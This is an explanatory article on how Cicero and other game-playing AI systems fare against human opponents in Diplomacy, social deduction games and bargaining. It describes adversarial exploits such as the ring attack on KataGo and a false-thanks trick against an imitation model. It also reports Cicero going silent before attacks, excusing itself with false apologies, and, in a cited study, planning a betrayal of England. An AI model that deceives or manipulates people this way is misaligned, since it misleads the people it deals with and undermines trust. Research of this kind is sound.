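# Language models against human opponents in negotiation, Diplomacy and social deduction games

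## The games, and what it means to adapt to an opponent

Researchers have tested language models (programs like ChatGPT, which learn from text to produce text) against people in three kinds of contest: bargaining over a price or a set of goods, the board game Diplomacy, and party games such as Werewolf in which some players hide whose side they are on. These contests differ from most tests of AI because the opponent can react to what the program does. When a program hunts for a bug in some code, the bug stays where it is, and the program can keep trying until something works. But a person who has seen the program's first attempt may refuse the second, lie about what comes next, or punish the program for trying.

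A system that does well by persistence may still fail against an adaptive opponent, meaning a player who changes behaviour in response to what the other side does. Researchers have measured this in games because the rules determine who won and logs record every move and message. The results depend heavily on whether the people knew that a machine was playing (informed opponents) or did not (uninformed opponents). They also depend on whether the machine was an off-the-shelf model, which is a general language model given only instructions, or a game-trained agent, which has extra training or planning for one particular game.

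### The rules

In Diplomacy, seven players each run one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, provinces that each sustain one army or fleet. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), every power starts with three centres except Russia, which has four, and a player who reaches 18 wins outright. Otherwise the survivors can agree to share a draw, or the game stops at a preset turn or time and the largest power wins. Players begin each turn by talking, in public or in private. Then they all secretly write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. There are no dice, and the only luck is in which country each player draws.

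The support rule forces players to talk. All units are equally strong, so an army cannot push another out of a province alone. A second unit has to give up its own move to help, and Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) lets that unit belong to another player. Promises of help are not binding. In one of the rulebook's examples, Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia and then orders it to stay, which blocks the German units lined up to follow. Because orders are simultaneous, Germany discovers the lie too late to respond that turn. It can respond on the next turn, through new orders and what it tells the other five players about Russia. Players call the ordinary game full-press Diplomacy and the version without messages no-press Diplomacy.

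Werewolf, also called Mafia, is the best-known social deduction game, a type of game in which some players hide their roles and the rest try to identify them through discussion and votes. The werewolves know who their fellow werewolves are, while the villagers know only how many there are. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, and each day the surviving players debate and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they eliminate every werewolf, and the werewolves win if they equal the villagers in number. Many groups add a seer or detective, who learns one player's true side each night. In *Mafia* (2008), Braverman, Etesami and Mossel proved that, for an even contest, the number of werewolves must grow with the square root of the number of players if there is no detective, but in direct proportion to the number of players if there is one. Raw win rates from Werewolf studies with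 different role lists therefore can't be compared directly.

Avalon also has hidden roles, but players are never eliminated. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with four Good players and two Evil ones. In each of up to five rounds, a leader proposes a party of two, three or four players for a quest, and everyone votes on the proposal. If they approve it, the party members vote in secret on the quest, and a single vote to fail is enough to make it fail. Good wins after three successful quests and Evil after three failed ones. This version leaves out the commercial game's special roles, the most important of which is Merlin, a Good player who knows who is Evil and must hide that knowledge.

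Two-party bargaining is the simplest contest to set up. Suppose a seller would accept any price from $60 up and a buyer would pay up to $100. These limits, the worst terms each would accept, are called reservation values, and normally neither side knows the other's. Any price between them is better for both than no deal. The two sides are dividing a surplus of $40, so at a price of $70 the seller gets $10 of it and the buyer gets $30. If they don't agree, both get nothing. A negotiator can therefore get a good average price on its completed deals but lose money overall by failing to close others, so a study that reports only the average price or only how often deals close is weak evidence of how well it negotiates.

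### What people can do, and what a machine can do back

A human player may first work out that a machine is present, or which seat it holds. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) told Diplomacy players that they would face Cicero, a game-trained agent from Meta, and asked them to guess which opponents were Cicero. The guesses improved as the game went on, and people who had played against Cicero before guessed better than first-timers.

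Noticing harms the machine only when people act on what they notice. They may retaliate, which means punishing the other side for something it did, such as by attacking an ally who broke a promise or rejecting an insulting offer even though they lose by doing so. They may also change strategy, during a game or between games, because they have found something that works.

The clearest case of a changed strategy comes from Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. Their attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. The attacker otherwise plays badly and loses to amateurs. A member of the research team who is an expert Go player studied the attacker's games, learned its method, and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public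 server in more than 90% of games without computer assistance.

A machine can respond to an opponent at three speeds. Within one game, a language model reads the conversation so far before it writes each message, so its reply could depend on what the person just did. Finding out whether it does, and whether that helps, takes an experiment. Recalculating every turn doesn't guarantee a useful response. KataGo searches ahead before each move, yet even when it searched ten million positions per move, it lost 72% of 50 games to the ring attack. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

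To adapt to an opponent from one game to the next, a system needs some memory of earlier games. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, built an agent for two miniature forms of poker that takes in the full record of earlier hands against the current opponent. In the larger of the two, it won about 1.0 big blinds (a forced opening bet) a hand from a pool of weak players, while a comparable agent without the record won about 0.5. Blanking out the record cut the agent's own winnings by roughly half. That is a large effect, but the weak players followed fixed scripts. The experiment therefore shows that memory helps against habits that never change, but not what happens once an opponent notices that the agent has learned them. An off-the-shelf language model usually starts each game with no record of earlier ones unless somebody puts notes on them into its instructions.

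The slowest response is retraining. KataGo learned by playing against copies of itself, and evidently never learned about the ring that way. In December 2022 its developers began using positions where the trick was already under way as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. A network from the following May, using only a light search, beat the original attacker in all 50 test games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though the network now searched much more deeply. Retraining therefore didn't protect KataGo against an attacker that was also allowed to learn, although each win now took more computing than before.

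### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate averages over the games people happened to play, with whatever information and practice they had at the time. It reflects responses within a game only as a net result, so if the humans retaliate and the machine recovers, the figure is the same as if neither had happened. Changes from game to game are visible only if the same people come back and the researchers report results in order of play. The record of one frozen version cannot show the effects of retraining. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, with professionals among its users, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before they did.

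Game theory has a measure for this hidden weakness, which a toy game can illustrate. A hider picks one of five boxes and a seeker opens one. A hider who picks uniformly at random gets caught one time in five, whatever the seeker does. If the hider instead picks box 1 in 60% of rounds and each of the others in 10%, the seeker's best response (the strategy that earns the most against this particular hider) is to open box 1 every time, which succeeds 60% of the time.

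| How often the seeker finds the hider | Seeker opens a random box | Seeker always opens box 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hider picks uniformly | 20% | 20% |
| Hider picks box 1 on 60% of rounds | 20% | 60% |
| Hider never picks box 1 | 20% | 0% |

Exploitability is how much an opponent who knows a player's strategy could gain by playing the best response to it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall for a strategy s as

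v* − v(s, b(s)),

where b(s) is the best response to s, v is the average payoff to the player using s, and v* is the value of the game, the most that player can guarantee against anybody. (For a pair of strategies they average the two players' shortfalls.) Score the hider 1 for each escape. Uniform hiding guarantees 0.8, so v* = 0.8. The hider with the favourite box escapes only 40% of the time from the best response, and the exploitability is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

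The left-hand column of the table shows that the careless hider has exactly the same record as the perfect one against a seeker who opens boxes at random, so no number of games against that seeker would reveal the flaw. An attentive seeker who sees where the hider was after each round would need about ten rounds to detect it, since a hider who chooses boxes uniformly at random has less than a 1% chance of picking box 1 six or more times in ten. The bottom row shows that adapting carries a risk, because a seeker who always opens box 1 has become predictable too, and a hider who notices this never gets caught again.

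Real systems show the same gap on a much larger scale. In the 2016 edition of an annual poker competition, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three programs in their matches against each other. For *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) took four strong entrants from several years, including that year's second and third, and played them against a simple opponent that could look up how each program would play any hand. All four were exploitable for more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. Exploitability also ranked the programs differently from head-to-head play, in which the least exploitable of the four had lost to one of the others.

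Folding every hand is still bad poker, and exploitability can also mislead. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest looking at how hard the exploit is to learn. Training the ring attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, so by that standard the exploit was neither trivial to learn nor out of reach.

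The formula also assumes two players whose gains and losses cancel out. In Diplomacy, six players can combine against the seventh, so no strategy guarantees a result, and nobody knows how to compute a best response to a player who may say anything. A cruder but practical substitute is to tell people they are playing a machine, let them play it repeatedly, give them a reason to win, and measure how far its results drop.

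### Chance baselines

A win rate also needs a baseline for comparison. With one winner and evenly matched players, each player wins 25% of the time in a four-player game and about 14% in seven-player Diplomacy, or less if some games end in draws. A 30% win rate would be poor in a two-player game but about double the baseline in Diplomacy.

When a model holds several seats in a game, the win rate expected by chance rises. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 Diplomacy games with two to four humans in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats, 99 of 168 in total. A Cicero won 20 of the games, or 83%, which should be compared with Cicero's 59% share of the seats rather than the 14% chance for a single seat. Per seat, Cicero won about one time in five, compared with one in seven by chance. That is still an advantage, but a much smaller one than comparing 83% with 14% would suggest. Results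 also depend on which country a player is given. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, playing France was worth 2.8 more supply centres than playing Russia, so an uneven draw of countries can look like a difference in skill.

In team games, the win rate expected from random play can be far from 50%. Rahimirad and colleagues had a Good team in Avalon act at random against four different Evil teams, 20 games each, and it won none of the 80, even when the Evil team also acted at random. This is probably because random parties usually include an Evil player. A random party of two out of six players contains no Evil player 40% of the time, a party of three 20%, and a party of four under 7%. If Evil members always sabotage, a Good team that picks parties at random gets the three successes it needs in roughly 4% of games. An Evil team that wins half its games of this version may therefore be playing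 quite badly, even though the same record would show a Good team playing much better than chance.

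## Cicero against Diplomacy players who did not know it was a machine

Between August and October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in an online league for full-press Diplomacy without telling the other players it was a machine. In Cicero, a language model writes the messages and a separate planning program picks the moves. That November, Meta (2022) described Cicero as the first AI to reach human-level performance in the game. Much of Cicero's design addresses a problem with earlier Diplomacy programs, which could play very well against copies of themselves but badly with people.

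### Why self-play was not enough

In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain forms of self-play are mathematically guaranteed, with enough computing, to converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, provided the game favours neither side. The program doesn't need to know anything about its opponent's habits.

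Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent named DORA this way, without any human games. They first tested it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. They invited top players of that version and let them practise against DORA as much as they liked, looking for weaknesses, before playing 26 games that counted. DORA averaged 87% of the points, or 78% after a correction for luck. However, when the researchers trained another program solely to beat DORA, it won about 86% of its games against DORA's strongest configuration. The guarantee covers the strategy that self-play would reach with unlimited computing, and DORA was still some way from it.

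With seven players there is no such guarantee, and the results were much worse. Researchers usually score these games by squaring each player's number of supply centres and dividing by the sum of everyone's squares. If four survivors hold 12, 10, 6 and 6 centres, they score about 46%, 32%, 11% and 11%. An even share among seven players is 14.3%. One copy of DORA scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built on human games, while one SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs. The researchers also trained a second DORA from a different random starting point, and each version scored under 8% against six copies of the other.

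The support rule explains how two strong players can fail together. Suppose two allies can take a province if one attacks and the other supports, and the support counts only if it names the move the partner makes. A group in which the western ally always attacks will succeed every time, and so will a group in which the eastern ally always attacks. But if a player moves from one group to the other, both allies may attack or both may support, and the attempt fails even though each is following a strategy that works in their own group. Self-play can settle on either custom, and more computing won't show which one people use. Language is the extreme case because nothing in self-play would lead a program to invent English.

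### Staying close to human play

The obvious alternative is to imitate people, but a program that only imitates also copies their mistakes. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a compromise named piKL. It begins with an imitation model, which has learned from records of human games how often people choose each move in a given position. A planner then looks for a strategy that scores well without straying too far from those predictions. For each player, it maximises

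U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π ∥ τ).

Here π is the player's strategy, which gives a probability for each possible set of orders. Its expected score, given what the other players are likely to do, is u(π), and τ is the predicted human play. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a)/τ(a)) over the moves a that the strategy picks. It is zero when π and τ are identical and grows as π favours moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets how strongly D counts against a strategy.

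With the other players' strategies fixed, the best π gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the move's expected score. Suppose people play a cautious move 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and the bold move has an expected score 0.05 higher on a scale where the whole game is worth 1.

| λ | Probability of the bold move |
|---|---|
| Extremely large | 10% |
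| 0.3 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.001 | Over 99.9% |

The planner predicts that a player will move as people usually do when λ is large, and will find the better move, however odd it looks, when λ is small. No single value suits both a beginner and an expert, so Meta's later agents draw λ at random from a range when they predict other people's moves. They use a small λ for their own moves, so they mostly play for points.

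### The Diplodocus tournament

Meta first tested this remedy without language. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built two versions of an agent named Diplodocus, using the piKL idea both during self-play and when choosing moves in real games. They then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts, in which each game had one machine and six people. The two versions of Diplodocus, DORA and BRBot played 50 games each. BRBot was trained to play an approximate best response to imitated human play.

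The organisers told the players that every game contained an AI but not which country it was playing. They also paid people by the hour instead of by result, to discourage collusion.

| Player | Average score (± one standard error) | Games | Rank among the 43 with at least five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 50 | 1 |
| Best-ranked human | 25% ± 6% | 13 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 50 | 3 |
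| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 50 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 50 | 32 |

The ranks come from a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength and the country played. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large enough to be good evidence that staying near human play fixed most of what was wrong with pure self-play. The gap between Diplodocus and the best people is well within the error margins, as the researchers acknowledge. A contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules specified.

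Players in Meta's earlier no-press experiments knew that a machine was in the game, but not which player it was. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the December 2022 paper on Cicero, that several of these players tried to identify the machine so that they could attack it. They often failed, because with no messages to read they had little to go on.

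Three expert players later reviewed a sample of the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. One thought Diplodocus-High was generally strong but unable to adapt. If another player declined its favoured alliance, it often kept proposing the same one. Another expert enjoyed Diplodocus-Low's play but found its reasons for switching allies predictable, and so potentially exploitable. The same expert complained that DORA did not "understand or account for vindictiveness". It seemed to play as if neighbours would act in their own best interests, even when they wanted revenge.

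In Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes a possible way to exploit the bot Diplodocus. As Germany, Diplodocus built fleets early and went for Scandinavia, which left its border with France weak. France could then attack, but most players didn't because a Germany full of ships did not look like a threat. An opponent who knew this habit could have attacked. Zijlstra himself learned from Diplodocus mostly by borrowing its ideas. When under attack, he started to run for easily defended regions instead of holding on to his home centres, and he says this helped him match the bot's results for a long time in one tournament. His account is one player's recollection and includes no counts.

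### How Cicero writes a message

Full-press Diplomacy also requires players to talk to each other. Meta built Cicero from several specialised parts, whereas later projects such as *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) let off-the-shelf models play the full game.

Cicero's messages are written by a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by current standards. Meta took a model already trained on internet text and trained it further on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games on the site webDiplomacy.net. For each message, the model receives the state of the board, recent orders, the sender's conversations so far and a skill rating from 1 to 5 for the player it should imitate. Meta set this rating to 5 during play. A model like this can produce convincing Diplomacy chat, but nothing makes the chat match the player's next moves.

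Cicero's messages are tied to its plans through intents. An intent is the set of planned moves, for both the sender and the recipient, on which a message is conditioned. Records of human games don't label intents, so the researchers had to infer them. The moves people went on to make were unreliable labels, because people lie and change their minds. The researchers therefore trained another model to predict moves from conversation, after removing the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. To find those turns, they estimated how likely somebody would be to open the next turn with a message like "you lied to me last turn". The trained model read each conversation up to a given message, with a made-up line of agreement added at the end, and predicted what the two players would do if they had just settled on that plan. In a test on 194 messages, its predictions contained the moves under discussion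 97% of the time, against 77% for a simpler method.

Once trained with these labels, the language model writes different messages for different plans. Playing England, Cicero asks France for support if it plans to land an army in Belgium, and offers support if it plans to let France have Belgium. Two expert players, both members of the research team, rated messages in 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. They judged 93% of messages consistent with the plan when the model had intents, 83% when it had only the board and the conversation, and 76% when it had only the conversation. They rated 37% of the messages written with intents as notably better than an average person's.

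The planning program supplies the intent. For each of the six other players, it runs piKL between Cicero and that player, using a prediction of human play based partly on their conversation. It plans for each pair separately because conversations are private. If Cicero and Austria agree to attack Turkey, Turkey shouldn't react to a deal it never heard about. The program then samples 1,000 combinations of orders for the other six and gives more weight to those that look coordinated, since these players have also been talking to each other. It then picks Cicero's best response, slightly favouring what a person would do after the same conversations.

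The pull toward common human moves is weak. Cicero uses a λ of 0.003 here, so a move that people choose nine times as often as another gets a bonus of 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.007. The bold move in the earlier example was worth 0.05 more, so Cicero would play it. The chosen orders become Cicero's half of the intent. For the recipient's half, Cicero selects the orders that would help it most from those the recipient might plausibly give, so the message tends to ask for them.

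Planning also protects Cicero from a simple trick. In one test position, a model trained to imitate human players gave a 94% chance that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium, and the model gave Belgium an 85% chance, even though England had made no such agreement. In human games, thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat thanks as a sign of one. A player who discovered this could have steered the model by thanking it for moves it had never agreed to. Cicero's planner also checks whether a move is in the player's interest, which according to the researchers removes the weakness.

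Cicero filters its messages last, because the language model still writes a lot of rubbish. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell real messages from corrupted ones, threw out 53% of its candidate messages in the league games. A second check removes messages that would make Cicero's planned orders look less likely. A third estimates how each of eight candidate messages would change the recipient's moves and, when enough is at stake, discards the worst three. This third check is meant to stop Cicero from telling a neighbour where it is about to attack.

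The filters had a side effect that players could in principle have noticed. Cicero rarely lied about its current plans (how honest that made it is disputed), so when it planned something hostile, the filter rejected most of the messages it could write. As Zijlstra describes it in Dharna and colleagues, Cicero then went quiet. If it still planned to work with the player it had just annoyed, it would often begin the next turn by apologising for not having seen their message in time, an excuse that was presumably common in the human games it learned from. Players frequently forgave it and kept cooperating, unless it used the excuse several times on the same person.

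### Three replies to an offer of a truce

The Cicero paper uses one position to show how conversation changes Cicero's plan. Cicero, playing France, has been fighting England and proposes that they stop, so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers gave Cicero three different replies to this proposal.

In the first, England agrees to take its fleet out of the English Channel if Cicero pulls its own fleet back to the North Atlantic. Cicero now predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw. Cicero moves its fleet back as agreed and starts to shift its armies away from the coast.

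In the second, England answers that Cicero has been fighting it all game and can't be trusted. Cicero puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%, keeps its armies on the coast and uses its fleet to attack Edinburgh.

In the third reply, England sets a trap by agreeing only if Cicero also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulls back the fleet but leaves the armies where they are, because vacating both places would make it too vulnerable. The planner gives a low value to any deal that would leave Cicero open to attack, without separately testing whether England is lying.

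One chosen position can't show how often this happens, but the league games give a rough measure. The researchers compared the orders Cicero gave with those it would have given before anyone had spoken that turn. They counted supports between Cicero and another player in which the supported unit made the move. Talking raised the number from about 2.1 to 2.6 a game, so Cicero did respond to conversation, and this improved its coordination. Human players in the same games managed about 3.5. That seems at odds with a line from Meta's publicity, quoted in PC Gamer's *Now Zuckerberg's building AIs to destroy us meatbags in grand strategy games*, that people "often favored working with Cicero over other human participants". Supports aren't a direct measure of whom people prefer, but if players had favoured Cicero as an ally, its number should have been closer to the human figure.

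Cicero's planner also judged conversation only by its effect on the current turn's moves and did not model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game, a limit the researchers acknowledge. A human player might do someone a small favour in 1902 in the hope of getting help in 1905. Cicero could do the same by accident, but its planner assigned no value to the goodwill. It also could not plan to ask a question, reveal information or explain itself, because its intents contained only moves.

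### The 2022 trial

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and a game took under two hours. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in all.

Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. Meta's headline was that Cicero had more than doubled the human average, which is true but slightly exaggerates its advantage. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so a higher score for Cicero also lowers its opponents' average. Cicero scored 1.8 times an even share of 14.3%, which is still a big advantage over 40 games.

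Cicero's rank depends on which participants are counted. It came tenth of 83, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game, and one lucky game can produce a very high average. Among the 46 participants who played more than once, it came fourth, which is the "top 10%" in the announcement. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second, behind a person who averaged 35% over 11 games. The trial shows that Cicero was a strong player, well above the average of this league, but not that it was better than the best people in it.

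The league games included an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, which Cicero won. The win adds less evidence than it might seem to, because participants who played more games had more chances to score well. The organisers ranked them by the average of their best three games and let them play up to six. Only six participants played five or more.

No player's messages during a game suggested that they thought they were talking to a machine. In a chat after one game, a player voiced a suspicion that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but other players did not take it up. Cicero still made mistakes, including messages that contradicted its own plans. In one test game it asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that such errors did not give rise to suspicion because players were in a hurry and people make similar errors. They expect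 longer negotiations to be harder for a system like Cicero.

### What opponents had no chance to do

The website told users that it took part in AI research and offered some games against machines, but Meta's team waited until the research was over to tell players in Cicero's games that one of them was a machine. The team partly wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human. It also expected that players who knew would hunt for the machine and treat it differently, making its skill hard to compare with a person's. Hiding the machine was a sensible way to measure how well Cicero plays Diplomacy, but it also removed most of the ways people could have adapted to a machine.

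Opponents could still retaliate within a game, and Cicero's score already reflects any losses from that. But they couldn't easily learn about Cicero from one game to the next, because the site hid usernames during play. Of the 82 people, 37 met Cicero only once. Another 18 met it five times or more, and they had no way of knowing during a game that the player running Turkey had run Austria the week before. Cicero could therefore keep using an excuse across the league even if it would fail on one person who heard it too often.

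Anonymity hid the human players' habits too, but it probably helped Cicero more. Learning one person's habits would help only in the games that person joined, while Cicero played in all 40. An opponent who could recognise Cicero and knew that its silence often meant an attack could have used that in every game against it. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* made a similar point about Cicero's reluctance to lie, which opponents could easily exploit if they knew about it.

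The fast format probably helped Cicero as well. On webDiplomacy, the top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. Five minutes is very little time for a person to hold six private conversations, but Meta ran each of Cicero's conversations on a separate machine.

The trial also can't separate the value of Cicero's messages from the value of its moves, because it tested the whole system at once. Meta's team tried to separate them in simulated games, but learned mainly that the simulations were misleading. Against six imitation agents, Cicero scored 32%. When the team let it send about four times as many messages, it scored 50%, and turning off the intents and message filters did not lower the score. The imitation agents had learned that friendly players send a lot of messages, so they treated frequent messages as a sign of friendship regardless of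 their content. Against six copies of Cicero, the extra messages raised the score only from 14.3% to 15.7%, which is within the margin of error. The simulated games could not show how much of Cicero's success with real people also depended on opponents misreading its habits. Wongkamjan and colleagues later tested Cicero against people who knew it was playing.

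## Cicero against Diplomacy players who knew

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games in which the human players knew beforehand that they would face Cicero. The players came from Diplomacy forums and earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours. They had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, twice as long as in Meta's league, and games typically stopped after fourteen movement turns.

The researchers also collected information that a normal game never records. Before talking each turn, the human players entered the moves they planned. They marked every message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and every message they received as true or a lie. Cicero's logs already contained its plans, so the researchers could compare what each player planned, told others and finally ordered.

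### Spotting the machine

An F-score measures how well people guessed who was a machine. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a person's Cicero labels that are correct with the share of real Ciceros that person labels. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. People meeting Cicero for the first time averaged 0.77 by the end, and returning players did better. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify the bot.

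The scores are weaker evidence than they look, because about two-thirds of the opponents each person faced were Ciceros. If the score treats Cicero as the target, a player who tossed a coin for each opponent would get about 0.57, and one who called every opponent a machine would get about 0.79. The rise from 0.58 to 0.81 could therefore mean that players learned to recognise Cicero or that they came to suspect everybody. The players themselves were unsure. In 42 survey responses, 29% agreed that they could identify all the AIs and 33% disagreed.

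People's behaviour is better evidence that they could tell which players were Ciceros. They marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Ciceros as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They also lied more to Ciceros than to other people.

### Lying to Cicero

People lied deliberately in 273 of their 5,151 messages to Ciceros (5.3%) and in 45 of their 2,276 messages to each other (2.0%), so a message to a Cicero was between two and three times as likely to be a lie. As shares of all human messages, lies to Ciceros made up 3.7% and lies to other people 0.6%. That difference is sixfold partly because about 70% of human messages went to Ciceros.

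Wongkamjan and colleagues say this is because people believed Cicero does not hold grudges, but they give no evidence of that belief. None of the seven survey statements they report results for is about grudges or why anyone lied. Other explanations seem just as likely. Players tend to lie to those they are about to attack, and Ciceros were usually the strongest powers on the board. Some people may simply feel less bad about lying to a program. People may also have been retaliating, since they suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. One could test this last explanation by checking in the records whether people lied more to a particular Cicero after marking one of its messages as a lie.

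Any players who believed that Cicero holds no grudges were roughly right. In a Reddit question session in December 2022, a member of Meta's team posting as MetaAI_Official wrote that Cicero always tries to maximise its own score. It might retaliate when all its moves are worth the same, for example when it is certain to lose, because it then plays like a person. Cicero reads earlier messages and recent orders, so an old lie can change its forecast of what the liar will do next. But it won't give up a supply centre to punish somebody, as an angry human might.

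People therefore risked little by lying to Cicero, but they may not have gained much either. Cicero's planner discounts promises that go against a player's interests, so a false promise is most likely to work when the promised move would have suited the liar anyway. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report whether the people who lied to Cicero most ended up with more supply centres.

### The results

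Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They held 59% of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games by chance. People held the other 69 seats and won at most four games, or about one for every 17 seats.

Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average in every country:

| Country | People | Cicero | Cicero's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
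| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Austria and Turkey both start with three centres, so people playing them typically lost most of what they began with. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people keep up with Cicero when their country has to coordinate fleets and armies, as Italy does, and fall behind when it doesn't, as with Austria, which has a short coastline. That doesn't explain the result for Turkey, which also needs both fleets and armies. The averages are also rough, since people played France 14 times but England only five.

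These results are limited evidence about informed opponents because each game had three to five Ciceros. The other players could not unite against a single machine, and a person who wanted allies usually had to find some of them among the machines. The study also had no comparison group of people who did not know Cicero was playing, so it shows that Cicero kept a large advantage against informed opponents but not how much the warning reduced that advantage.

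### Who persuaded whom

The researchers counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient ended up ordering the suggested move and had not planned it before the conversation. About 8% of messages contained a suggestion, whether a person or a Cicero was writing. The success rates were:

| | Suggestion to a person | Suggestion to a Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| From a person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| From a Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

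The safest comparison is between senders writing to the same kind of recipient. People accepted about twice as many suggestions from each other as from Cicero. Comparing recipients is harder, because a person may enter a half-formed plan before the conversation starts and finish it while talking, which makes people look easier to persuade than they are.

Cicero's rate is low partly because it tends to suggest moves that the recipient is already fairly likely to make. If the recipient makes the suggested move but had already planned it, the suggestion counts as a failure.

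Cicero also made up for much of the difference by writing more, sending about 205 messages per seat compared with about 107 for people. The 24 games included about 270 pairings of a person with a Cicero. Applying the rates above to the message counts gives about 60 successful suggestions from Ciceros to people, or 0.22 per pairing, compared with about 0.27 for one person writing to another. People were clearly better per suggestion, but over a whole game Cicero changed a given person's moves nearly as often as another human did.

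### Moves or messages

If Cicero was less persuasive than people and still won, its advantage probably came mainly from its moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to test this with 180 games played entirely by Ciceros, seven per game. Four of the seven were mute. The other three could send one kind of message: ordinary Cicero messages, only the messages about game actions, or messages picked at random from old human games. The random messages matched the sender's and recipient's countries and the year, so they looked slightly plausible, but they were unrelated to the position on the board.

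The kind of message made almost no difference. Messages about game actions did best, but they were worth only 0.2 supply centres more than random ones (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), compared with a gap of 2.8 centres between France and Russia in the same games. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, a university news article by Lee about the study, quotes co-author Jonathan May as saying that Cicero is good because it "knows what moves to make", but that "if you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage."

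These games are limited evidence about human opponents, because the recipients were all copies of Cicero. Cicero takes up only 7% of another Cicero's suggestions, so scrambling the messages could do little harm. In Meta's own simulations, extra messages had also barely helped Cicero against copies of itself.

Sending messages may also help even if their content is poor. The blog post *On the Diplomacy AI* points out that people write a lot to players they want as allies and become curt with those they are about to attack. A player who suddenly goes quiet therefore looks like a threat. If Cicero stopped writing to human players, they might well turn on it, which can't happen in the same way when the other players are Ciceros.

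Restricting Cicero's messages in games against people would settle this. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten such games, in which Cicero could write only about moves, but all 24 games in the study used the full version. The study supports a narrower conclusion, that deceiving Cicero or resisting it in conversation was not enough to overcome its tactics. People lied to it and turned down about nine in ten of its suggestions, and it still won most of the games.

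### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, said on Twitter that Cicero was designed to "never intentionally backstab", but that "sometimes it changes its mind", according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. Andrew Goff, an expert player on the project, told Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie, even when it told players outright that it was attacking them.

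In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts of Cicero's games and called it "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agrees with Germany that Germany will invade the North Sea. It then promises England that it will defend England if anyone invades there. Once England believes this, Cicero tells Germany that they are ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero planned the betrayal with Germany before making its promise to England.

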